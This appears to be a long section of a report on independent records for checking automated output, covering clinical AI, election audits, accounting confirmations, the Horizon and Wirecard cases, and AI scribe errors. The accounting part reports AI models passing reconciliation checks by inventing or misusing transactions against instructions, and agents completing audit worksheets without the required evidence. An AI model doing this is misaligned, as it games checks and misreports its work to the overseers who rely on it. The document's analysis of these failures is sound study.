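High agreement with an AI can prove little when people record their judgment after seeing its output. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the list, the review treats the figure as a measure of agreement, not accuracy. Statements of confidence have the same weakness. When radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed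 only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

None of these trials tested a doctor signing a note that an AI had written. The voters are the closest comparison because they also received a finished text from a machine. Without prompting, about one in 15 of them reported the error in it.

### The case for showing the AI first

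Many clinicians would object that their job is to get the diagnosis right, not to produce clean evidence for auditors, and that AI help makes them more accurate. Good evidence supports the claim about accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians with AI help listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2% without it, and that the AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that AI also helped radiologists detect breast cancer on screening mammograms more accurately.

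These studies compare having AI help with having none. There is less evidence on when the help should arrive. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. Clinicians can also give the AI's output too little weight. A talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* covered 227 radiologists who, for this reason, gained no accuracy on average from an AI that outperformed most of them.

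Figures from Fogliato and colleagues allow a rough comparison of seeing the AI's output from the start with reading the image first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who had the output from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. For those who read first, the figures were 94% and 66%. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 findings. Radiologists who start with its output get 943 right, and those who read first get 926. But the first group corrects only 31 of the AI's 50 errors, while the second corrects 33. At these rates, starting with the AI gives more correct answers overall unless the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the differences are within the study's margin of error and the Nottingham readers lost far more than 4 points on the cancers that the AI missed.

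Patients may thus do slightly better on average when the AI goes first, but more of the remaining errors are the AI's own, and nobody has a separate reading that could reveal them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a call for radiologists to read each case unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's output. Doing this for every case is probably worthwhile where a missed finding could kill someone. Elsewhere, a hospital could do it for a random 5% of cases. At 100,000 cases a year, that would produce 5,000 independent readings for measuring the AI's errors, and the other 95,000 cases would keep any benefit of starting with the AI. The hospital could also pay a second radiologist to read the sample without the AI, so that no patient loses that benefit. The studies were too short to show whether people would keep making a real effort on the first reading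 when they knew they could see the AI's answer right afterwards.

Hiding the AI's answer usually doesn't make a person's check of plain facts less accurate. A storekeeper can count cartons just as well without seeing the AI's prediction of 400, so the form at the loading dock should leave the quantity blank.

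## Election audits in practice

In an election, paper ballots provide a separate record for checking the machine count. Hand counts of paper ballots have exposed large machine errors, and several US states now check a sample of ballots after every major election. These checks have also shown that officials can easily lose track of the ballots.

### Northampton County: from 164 votes to 26,142

In November 2019, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, used new touchscreen machines that counted their votes and printed them on paper. Election Law Blog quotes a New York Times report that the machines gave Abe Kassis, a candidate for judge, 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots. Election workers in two wards noticed that their results showed no votes for one candidate (WITF, 2019), and the county asked the state to approve an immediate recount. According to Hess's *Statement from Northampton County's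 Election Office*, the state told the county to use the paper ballots instead of the machine count. The paper count showed that Kassis had won by 26,142 votes to 25,137.

According to Spotlight PA (2020), the manufacturer later explained that the software had treated an on-screen instruction box as a candidate. The same machines had printed the paper records, so these were good records only because the fault affected the counting, not the printing.

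People also found the error because the result was absurd. If the machines had lost 4% of Kassis's votes, his opponent would have appeared to win by 41 votes, and the totals would have looked ordinary. A county that examines the paper only when a result looks strange would probably have missed the error.

### Windham: creases that counted as votes

The town of Windham, New Hampshire, elects four state representatives. In November 2020 its scanners put Kristi St. Laurent, a Democrat, 24 votes behind the Republican in fourth place, Julius Soti. She asked for a hand recount, which left her 420 votes behind. The state legislature then ordered an audit to find out why the two counts differed, and its auditors counted the ballots by hand again:

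| Candidate | Scanners, November 2020 | Hand recount, November 2020 | Audit hand count, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Laurent | 4,456 | 4,357 | 4,355 |
| Soti | 4,480 | 4,777 | 4,776 |
| Lynn | 4,786 | 5,089 | 5,089 |
| McMahon | 5,256 | 5,554 | 5,554 |
| Griffin | 5,292 | 5,591 | 5,591 |

Hursti, Lindeman and Stark (*New Hampshire SB 43 Forensic Audit Report*, 2021) traced most of the difference to a machine the town had used to fold absentee ballots, which often put the crease through the oval beside St. Laurent's name. The scanners read about 44% of the creases through ovals as marks. If a voter had chosen fewer than four candidates, the crease could give St. Laurent a false vote. If the voter had chosen all four Republicans, the scanner could read the crease as a fifth choice, one more than allowed, and reject the votes.

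The auditors also ran the ballots through the same four scanners again. This time Soti got between 4,700 and 4,744 votes, much closer to the hand count. The auditors believe six months of flat storage had softened the creases. A machine recount alone would therefore have hidden most of the original error. Two separate hand counts, by contrast, agreed to within two votes for every candidate.

The same four Republicans won in every count. But Princeton CITP's *New Hampshire Election Audit, part 2* points out that no routine check had caught a 300-vote error. The error was discovered because one candidate happened to ask for a recount.

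### Colorado's routine audits

Colorado checks its election results whether or not anyone complains. Its legislature voted in 2009 to require risk-limiting audits, but the technology took so long to develop that the first audit was in November 2017, according to CPR News (2022). The audits now cover 63 of the state's 64 counties, and the other counts its ballots by hand.

In 2025, Colorado's county clerks finished counting on 14 November. Three days later, state officials generated a random 20-digit number in public, and by 19 November the counties had finished checking the ballots selected with it. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2025), auditors compared 208 of 191,186 ballot cards with the scanners' readings and found no mismatches. In Denver, they checked 213 of 385,029 cards and found one mismatch, in a contest that was not under audit.

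The Colorado Department of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* sorts the year's mismatches by likely cause. Some voters left ambiguous marks, and some election judges misread a voter's intent before the audit. Auditors sometimes entered the wrong choice or fetched the wrong ballot. In one narrow situation, the scanning system counted a choice that the voter had tried to cancel without choosing anyone else.

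The department states in *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025) that no audit has found a mismatch caused by the voting system failing to work as intended. That statement can be true despite the cancelled votes, because the system handled them as designed. The department's own staff assigned the causes of mismatches, and they describe their findings as not definitive.

As of 2022, no Colorado audit had led to a full recount. This is good evidence that the state's scanners are accurate, but weaker evidence that the audits would catch a wrong winner, because there is no sign that any audited contest has had one. Confidence that the audits would catch a wrong winner still comes mainly from the mathematics behind them.

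Other states can't easily copy Colorado's method of comparing single ballots. Colorado votes by mail and scans ballots centrally, so staff can match each paper ballot to the scanner's record of it. Scanners in polling places usually shuffle the ballots to keep votes secret. In *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2024) say they know of no mass-produced polling-place scanner that keeps the records needed for such a comparison.

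### Georgia counts five million ballots by hand

Georgia's machine count of the 2020 presidential contest gave Joe Biden a lead of 0.3%. The Carter Center explains that, with a margin that small, retrieving a sample would have been harder than counting every ballot. All 159 counties therefore counted their ballots by hand, and the hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Donald Trump 2,462,857.

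VotingWorks, the non-profit that helped run the audit, reported in its *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) that the hand count's statewide total differed from the machine count by 0.1053% (roughly 5,300 votes) and the margin by 0.0099% (roughly 500 votes). No county's margin changed by more than 0.73%. The hand count also turned up thousands of ballots that counties had left out of the first count, in some cases because staff had not uploaded a memory card.

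The Georgia Secretary of State attributed the differences between the counts to human error and cited research in which hand counts were off by up to 2%. Stark (2024) replies in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that the research was a laboratory study with 108 participants and that nobody has established what went wrong in Georgia. In one Fulton County precinct, the first machine count gave Trump 193 election-day votes, the machine recount gave him 162 and the hand count gave him 243.

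Much of what Stark found was poor bookkeeping. Fulton County's counting teams recorded their results on paper tally sheets, and other workers typed the results into a database. The county's files contain 1,927 sheets, but the published spreadsheet has 1,916 rows for the county. The 11 sheets that Stark found missing held 2,288 votes for Biden and 1,582 for Trump. Including them would have widened Biden's lead by 706 votes, so the omission did not favour the winner. Comparing the number of sheets with the number of rows would have revealed the error.

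In the county's machine recount, by contrast, staff scanned one run of 214 printed ballots twice within about five minutes and scanned some other ballots three times. Stark thinks the county would have noticed the repeated scans if it had compared the numbers of ballots, voters and scans.

Stark reports no sign of widespread fraud but concludes that the counts could not establish who won, because nobody can show that the set of ballots was complete. That conclusion is stricter than most officials would accept, since all three counts put Biden ahead. The hand count seems reasonable evidence that Georgia's scanners did not badly misread ballots statewide, although Stark doubts even this. It is poor evidence that officials counted every valid ballot exactly once. Counting more ballots could not have fixed this, because officials lacked a trustworthy record of how many ballots there should have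 been.

A badly run review can also damage the record it is supposed to check. After the 2020 election, partisan officials in Arizona and elsewhere hired unqualified people to examine ballots, and Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* reports that these efforts compromised both the ballots and the machines. Windham's auditors took much more care: state police guarded the building day and night, cameras streamed the room to the public, and no Windham official took part.

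### Unaudited contests and unreadable codes

Stark warns that an audit of one contest doesn't show that officials decided any other contest correctly. In Windham, for example, the hand count of the US Senate race found only 20 more votes for the named candidates than the scanners had counted. An audit of that race alone would not have revealed that the same scanners, reading the same ballots, had missed about 300 votes for each of four candidates further down the ballot.

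Georgia's in-person voters make their choices on a touchscreen that prints their ballot, so a hand count would not catch a misprint unless the voter had reported it. In the Michigan mock election, few voters reported misprints without prompting. According to Stark, Georgia had no procedure for logging or investigating such complaints.

The Georgia printout lists the voter's choices in words, but the scanner counts a QR code on the same sheet. Auditors count the words by hand, so if the codes and words disagreed often enough to change a winner, the hand count should differ from the machine count. The audit protects only the contests that auditors examine. In all the others, the official result depends on a code that voters can't read.

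Georgia greatly reduced this gap in November 2026 by auditing 20 contests. *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports that auditors examined 600 batches holding 1,050,204 ballots. They made about 1.5 million checks, each of one ballot for one contest, and 99.98% matched. If those figures are right, the codes and the words agreed closely in the audited contests, though this does not show that the words matched what voters chose.

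### Questions outside the audit

An audit begins with marked ballots, so it cannot show whether the people who marked them were entitled to vote. Because ballots are secret, officials who learned that 50 ineligible people had voted could not pick out their ballots, and even a perfect hand count would include them all. Hursti and colleagues, whose task in Windham was to explain the count, did not examine the accuracy of eligibility decisions, partly for this reason.

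Auditors also cannot detect coercion from the ballots, because a ballot marked under pressure from an employer or a relative looks like any other. Nor can they detect mistakes caused by a misleading layout. If a confusing column leads thousands of people to mark the wrong name, auditors will correctly count those marks for that name. Officials need other evidence for these problems, such as registration records, complaints from voters and trials of the ballot design before printing.

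### Public confidence

Officials often defend audits as a way to build trust. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, audits can instil trust in close results, and Carter Center observers thought that Georgia's hand count should increase confidence in the state's elections. Both claims are informed opinions rather than measurements of voters' beliefs before and after an audit.

Audits may not persuade people who distrust an election result. In June 2026, more than five years after Georgia counted every ballot by hand, Thanawala and Brumback (2026) reported in *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* that Trump was still repeating false claims of a stolen election. In *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, Radcliffe (2026) reports that when Texas began its first mandatory audit that November, one critic called it "worse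 than useless" and another wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". The second critic also wanted the state to publish every chain-of-custody record. That demand is sensible whatever its motive, because a sample of ballots can't prove how the ballots were handled.

### The law in late 2026

At least six states require risk-limiting audits by law. *Risk Limiting Audits*, an explainer, lists Colorado, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia. Texas now also requires them. Its legislature passed the requirement in 2021, and after pilots the audits became mandatory for statewide elections after 31 August 2026. The first mandatory audit includes the US Senate race, which James Talarico won by 12 percentage points.

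Other totals are higher because definitions vary. In a federal survey, 24% of states reported requiring such an audit in 2024, according to a correction by the Election Assistance Commission (2026). The Movement Advancement Project (2026) counts 16 states because it includes optional audits and pilots. Its list adds California, Connecticut, Indiana, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington.

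A legal requirement to audit can also be narrow. Virginia holds an audit every year, but its November 2025 audit covered only one seat in the state's House of Delegates, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*.

Georgia made the largest changes in 2026. Its new law extended the audits to the US Senate race, all 14 congressional seats, four named state offices and a fifth drawn at random. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* gives the maximum risk limit as 6% in 2026 and 5% from 2028.

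Georgia's voting equipment has changed less. An earlier state law would have banned counting by QR code from July 2026, but the state had not found a replacement, and in June lawmakers postponed the ban until 2028. They also required hand recounts for certain state offices when the race is one of the top two on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point. WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia’s ballot QR code bill* reports that lawmakers told a committee planning the next system to concentrate on hand-marked ballots. Dominion, which made Georgia's machines, changed owners in 2025 and is now called Liberty Vote.

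### Features that made the method workable

Election audits work partly because two people can usually look at a paper ballot and agree which name is marked. Deliveries and payments are similarly easy to agree on, but deciding whether an AI's summary of a consultation is faithful takes more judgment, so auditors would disagree more often.

Election deadlines also help auditors. Colorado's counties had to approve their 2025 totals by 26 November and finish any mandatory recounts by 5 December. Auditors therefore examine fresh evidence before the winners take office, whereas the ballot creases had already softened by the time of Windham's audit. An organization that uses AI would have to set its own deadline, such as the day before a payment goes out.

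The public draw makes the sample hard to rig. Georgia and Texas roll 20 ten-sided dice, and Colorado publishes its 20 digits along with the source code of its selection program. A company could get most of this benefit by having an outside auditor roll the dice after the AI's log is final.

Finally, the law provides a way to correct the result. Texas can order a full hand recount if its sample is unconvincing. In Northampton County, the state's instruction to use the paper records let officials replace a useless count overnight, without a new election. A company could similarly state in its payment policy that it pays for the quantity on the dock receipt when the AI's entry differs.

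## Accounting: outside confirmations and AI bookkeeping

Election auditors can check results against one authoritative record, the paper ballots, but a company's auditor works from hundreds of documents by many writers, some of whom gain from a misleading figure. Auditing standards therefore rank evidence by who produced it and how it reached the auditor.

Suppose a company's accounts include $200,000 in the bank. The auditor could rely on any of these, from the weakest to the strongest:

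1. the finance manager's word
2. the company's own ledger
3. a bank statement that the company's staff hand over
4. a reply that the bank sends straight to the auditor

The ranking depends largely on how many people would have to cheat. One person in the finance office can falsify the ledger or edit a statement. To falsify the bank's reply, that person needs help inside the bank or a way to intercept the reply. The ranking can vary, since good internal controls make a ledger more trustworthy, and an original document is better evidence than a scan.

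### How a confirmation works

The bank's reply is an external confirmation, an outside party's direct response to an auditor's question. PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310*, a speech by a board member of the US audit regulator, notes that auditors have long used confirmations on nearly every audit.

To confirm what customers owe a company, the auditor selects some of the customers and checks that their addresses are genuine. The auditor, not the company, asks them to confirm the amounts, and they reply to the auditor. If a customer disputes the amount, the auditor finds out why. If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor can look for other evidence, such as a later payment from that customer on the bank statement.

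A confirmation's value as evidence depends on how the request is worded. Some requests ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees, but silence may just mean that nobody opened the letter. Others state the balance and ask the customer to agree, which makes it easy to sign without checking. Leaving the amount blank avoids this problem, which is also why the storekeeper's form should leave the quantity blank, but fewer people answer such requests. Even a careful reply doesn't show that the customer can pay the debt.

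The current US standard, AS 2310, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, according to the PCAOB. For cash held by others and for most money owed by customers, the auditor must either send confirmations or read the information directly in the outside party's own records. If neither is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor may use other evidence that originated outside the company. The auditor must also keep control of the requests and replies. The international standard, ISA 505, similarly requires auditors to control the requests and to get further evidence if a reply looks unreliable. But it lets them decide when to use confirmations, based on the risks in each audit.

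### Why the starting point matters

A company can mislead investors by inventing sales or hiding bills. The auditor checks for invented sales by picking sales from the ledger and looking for the customer's order and proof of delivery. To check for hidden bills, the auditor has to start outside the ledger, as with the payment missing from the invoice AI's log. For example, the auditor can check whether payments made just after the end of the year settled debts that belonged in the previous year's accounts.

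The same reasoning applies to choosing who gets a confirmation request. Customers with large balances are good candidates, because the risk is that they owe less than the ledger shows. With suppliers, the risk is that the company owes more than the ledger shows, so it can be worth writing to a regular supplier whose recorded balance is zero.

The invoice AI's auditor relied on matching the order, the receipt and the invoice, which guards against paying for things that never arrived. Suppose a fraudster emails an $8,000 invoice for printer toner. The company has no order for toner, so it doesn't pay. If the fraudster uses a stolen order number, the invoice still fails the check, because there is no dock receipt or the company has already used the receipt to pay the real supplier. But if one AI can create both the order and the receipt, a false invoice could pass.

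Matching also misses a common fraud in which someone impersonating a real supplier emails to ask for payment to a new bank account. The goods have arrived and all three documents agree, but the money goes to the wrong person. An employee can catch this by phoning the supplier, using a number from the company's own files and not the email.

### Accountants working with AI

The best evidence from ordinary bookkeeping is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), for which Choi and Xie, researchers at Stanford and MIT, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They also closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail, with no fall in quality, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*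 (2025).

These are large gains, but the firms had chosen to use AI and may have been better organised to begin with. Choi and Xie acknowledged this problem and planned an experiment with about 300 accountants to address it. The field data also came from a company that sells AI accounting software. A fast close and a detailed ledger are measures of productivity, and an AI could achieve both while making wrong entries.

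The software flagged entries when its confidence was low. Stanford GSB reports that senior accountants stepped in when confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even flagged entries. Better training could help junior staff catch errors in flagged entries, but not errors in entries the software rates as certain, because the same system produces both the entry and the flag. An accountant would need the invoice or the bank statement to find those errors.

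### Books that balance for the wrong reason

In 2025, Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested how well models could close a real software company's books month after month, using a year of its financial data. Penrose is a New York company that works on AI for accounting, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It compared the models' results with a human accountant's. According to findings quoted in Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but errors later accumulated until balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

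The models had nevertheless passed the test's reconciliation checks. According to Penrose's write-up, quoted in a discussion thread on frontpage, they could do so by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. The instructions had explicitly forbidden this.

Such a check can fail. Suppose the ledger shows $50,000 in the bank but the bank statement shows $49,800, because the AI missed a $200 refund to a customer. The AI then invents a $200 bank charge, and the totals agree. Comparing the ledger with the statement line by line would expose both mistakes, because the refund appears only on the statement and the charge only in the ledger.

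An AI that fills the gap with an unrelated but genuine payment is harder to catch, because that payment appears on a bank statement. The auditor would need its date or the supplier's invoice to see that it belongs to another month or another account. The bank balance is therefore a weak check on an AI bookkeeper that has access to the figure it has to reach, and checking the individual lines of the statement is a much stronger one.

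The models in that test are now well out of date. Two tests from 2026 used newer models, but neither repeated the month-after-month design. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time.

In another test, a program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's own entries and reported any differences to the model, which could then revise its answer once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But some sets contained documents that contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, the share of these contradictions that the models correctly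 identified fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B, and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Only 23 sets were contradictory, so Gemini's drop is three cases and could be chance, while Haiku's is twelve. Tumpati and colleagues attribute the effect to the feedback, which pushed models to reconcile the figures instead of questioning the documents. A company that makes its AI keep working until the accounts balance may create the same pressure. Letting the AI stop and leave a difference unexplained would be safer.

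Agreement between two internal records is also weak evidence that they are correct. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a law firm whose staff had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as the firm's own expense, instead of in an account for costs advanced on behalf of clients. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that this account and its supporting ledger both stood at zero, and concluded that no adjustment was needed. The two balances matched because the same $23,500 was missing from both. The model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the agreement on recovering costs, which would have shown where the fees belonged.

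In another case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted. It had accepted a report by the charity's own program director as the donor's written permission. It should have asked for a letter from the donor.

Across 160 tasks, Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. These scores probably understate how well AI handles routine bookkeeping, because the researchers selected tasks on which earlier models had done badly. The test's makers have commercial interests. Mercor supplies expert-written training and test material to AI developers, and its partner Ramp sells finance software.

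### AI on the auditor's side

Auditors are adopting AI too, and it can misjudge which evidence to trust. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the kind of work audit firms give junior staff. Each model received an invented company's files and a worksheet to complete. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met every grading criterion in 69% of attempts, but did so in all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. The models typically took seven to twelve minutes per worksheet, while auditors estimated two to twelve hours for the same work, not counting senior review and corrections. Modus Audit, which employs several of the researchers, supported the work.

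In some cases, agents relied on weaker evidence than they should have. For example, they checked customers' payments against a report prepared by the audited company instead of the bank statement. In other cases, agents lacked the evidence a procedure required and completed the worksheet with whatever they had instead of leaving the item open. Both errors would defeat the purpose of collecting outside records, because the auditor would have a finished worksheet and might not notice that the company had supplied the proof of its own figures.

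Huang and colleagues also asked models to review and correct completed worksheets. Opus 5.5 raised the share that met every criterion from 29% to 62%, but more than a third of the worksheets still contained an error.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance in March 2026 on generative AI and AI agents in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and stresses that the human auditor is always accountable. The nearest US rule isn't specific to AI. It is a recent PCAOB rule that requires auditors to test whether a company has altered electronic information it received from outside sources.

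The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that AI tools can invent, omit or distort information, and that reviewers may trust them too readily. In one of its examples, an audit firm uses a tool to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well, and to use the summary to decide where to look more closely. It considers a lighter review but doubts current models are consistent enough for it.

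The guidance lets auditors use professional judgment to decide how much to check, and accepts less review of a tool that has performed well in tests. This is reasonable for a summary that only directs an auditor's attention, but riskier when the AI's output itself becomes the evidence. The FRC also suggests that a model can usefully review another model's work, or even its own if given different instructions. But Kohli found that models from different companies share many of their errors, so this kind of review is probably less reliable than a check against the original minutes.

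### The Post Office: one record and a legal presumption

Between 1999 and 2015, the UK's Post Office and other bodies prosecuted more than 900 people based on figures from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Many were subpostmasters, self-employed managers who ran local branches and had to cover any losses they were responsible for.

Suppose Horizon's figures implied that a branch should hold £30,000, but the manager counted £25,000 in the safe. The manager's count was an independent record of the cash, but there was no independent record of how much should have been there, because that figure came from thousands of transactions stored in Horizon. The £5,000 difference could have been due to theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault. Without another record of the transactions, the manager couldn't show which.

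Sometimes another record did exist. In 2015, a fault at the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, making the branch appear £24,000 short. There had been only one pouch of money, and a receipt for it could prove the error. A manager would have needed a separate record of every transaction to explain a shortfall that had built up over months of stamp sales, pension payments and bank withdrawals.

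Managers also had to accept Horizon's figures, or arrange to settle the difference, before they could move on to the next accounting period. Some signed accounts that they knew did not match their cash, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting.

In the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in 2019 that the original version of Horizon was not at all robust. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager knowing. The Post Office had nevertheless treated the accounts as the manager's own statement. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

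English law made the figures harder to challenge. From 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it was hard to meet and could exclude reliable evidence. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant could rebut the presumption in principle, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults.

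From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption, but this did not itself change the law. It is difficult to protect defendants without requiring an expert witness for every text message and breath test. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed that the party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and how it manages them. This is a sensible minimum, but it can't reveal unknown faults. When a system's figure is the main evidence that money is missing, a court should also ask what independent record supports that figure.

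The same problem could arise if a company accused a storekeeper of stealing 60 cartons because its AI had logged 400 and only 340 were on the shelf. If the storekeeper had kept a signed copy of the dock receipt, it would quickly settle the dispute by showing how many cartons arrived. An independent record can protect people whom a system wrongly blames, so they should be able to get a copy.

### Wirecard: outside documents that were false

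Unlike the subpostmasters, the German payments company Wirecard appeared to have outside records to support its case. Its accounts included €1.9 billion that it said was in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, and documents in the banks' names supported this. In June 2020, both banks said the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. The company's auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

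EY had approved the accounts in earlier years, when much of the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for several years EY had not obtained confirmation directly from that bank and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee said to manage the accounts. EY has described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

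ISA 505 was already in force and required auditors to control their confirmation requests, so a missing rule does not explain the failure. Nor does the case show that confirmations are useless, since the fraud collapsed when the banks themselves answered. But a document with a bank's name on it is independent only if the bank wrote it and nobody else could change it on the way. For the same balance, the people who could deceive the auditor depend on the route:

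| How the balance reaches the auditor | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|
| The bank replies to the auditor, who found the address independently | Someone inside the bank |
| The auditor reads the account in the bank's own system | Someone inside the bank |
| A trustee forwards the bank's letter | The trustee, or someone inside the bank |
| The company forwards a statement or screenshot | The company's staff or its AI agent, or someone inside the bank |

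Even the first two routes aren't perfect. According to press reports from 2020, the Philippine banks linked some of the false papers to their own junior employees. An auditor therefore needs a reply from the department that keeps the accounts, not just anyone with a bank email address.

An AI agent could weaken a confirmation without forging anything. If it keeps the list of customers' and banks' addresses, a wrong entry could send the auditor's request to the wrong person, who might confirm whatever the request says. If it reads incoming replies and passes on a summary, the auditor is relying on the AI's account of what the bank wrote. An agent can safely draft the letters and chase late replies, but the auditor should get the addresses from another source and open the replies in a mailbox that the agent can't edit.

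## Medicine: source recordings and outcome registers

A bank records every payment whether or not an auditor asks, but a medical consultation used to leave little except the doctor's note. AI now often writes that note from a recording, which is an independent record of the conversation but is usually deleted after a few days or weeks. If an AI predicts harm and doctors prevent it, an auditor also can't tell from the outcome whether the prediction was right, a problem that bookkeeping mostly lacks.

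### From the conversation to the signed note

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. A scribe typically works in four steps:

1. A phone or computer records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript and labels the speakers.
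3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript.
4. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and the note goes into the patient's record.

Unlike a transcript, which should contain every word, a note should leave most of them out. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that deciding what to omit takes judgment.

The audio is the only one of the scribe's materials that is independent of the AI. The AI wrote the transcript, even though it looks like a source document. If the speech recognition transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the transcript and the note will both show the same wrong dose. The New York Times article cites a small 2024 study in which four transcription programs were all less accurate for Black patients than for white ones.

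Audio recordings also miss anything that isn't said aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe documenting 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines got 98% of the details right with video and 81% with audio alone. Its accuracy on the strength and form of each drug fell from 97% to 28% without video, presumably because that information was on the packet.

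### How often the notes are wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. AI models searched the notes and proposed 5,898 errors that seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to settle ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records. With them, they might not have invented names and dates. Excluding those inventions, the figure is 24.8%.

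Some of the errors were dangerous. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

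The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors that it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians checked samples of the errors that the model had upheld, and one agreed with 20 of 21 and the other with 12 of 12. But between them they also accepted all 13 rejected errors mixed into the samples. Either the strict standard misses real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker flags.

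In real clinics, the reviewer is usually the doctor who saw the patient. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to assess 356 AI drafts from their own visits in 2024. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, a similar rate despite the very different methods. However, the Davis physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and they worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report the omission of anything they had forgotten.

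Some published rates look much lower because they count sentences instead of notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would have at least one error.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and studies comparing them with AI notes have had mixed results. Healthcare Dive describes a study in which graders scored the notes of 11 AI scribes below those of 18 clinicians in all ten areas assessed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which compared 18 pairs of notes, the AI's notes were slightly less accurate than the clinicians' but more thorough.

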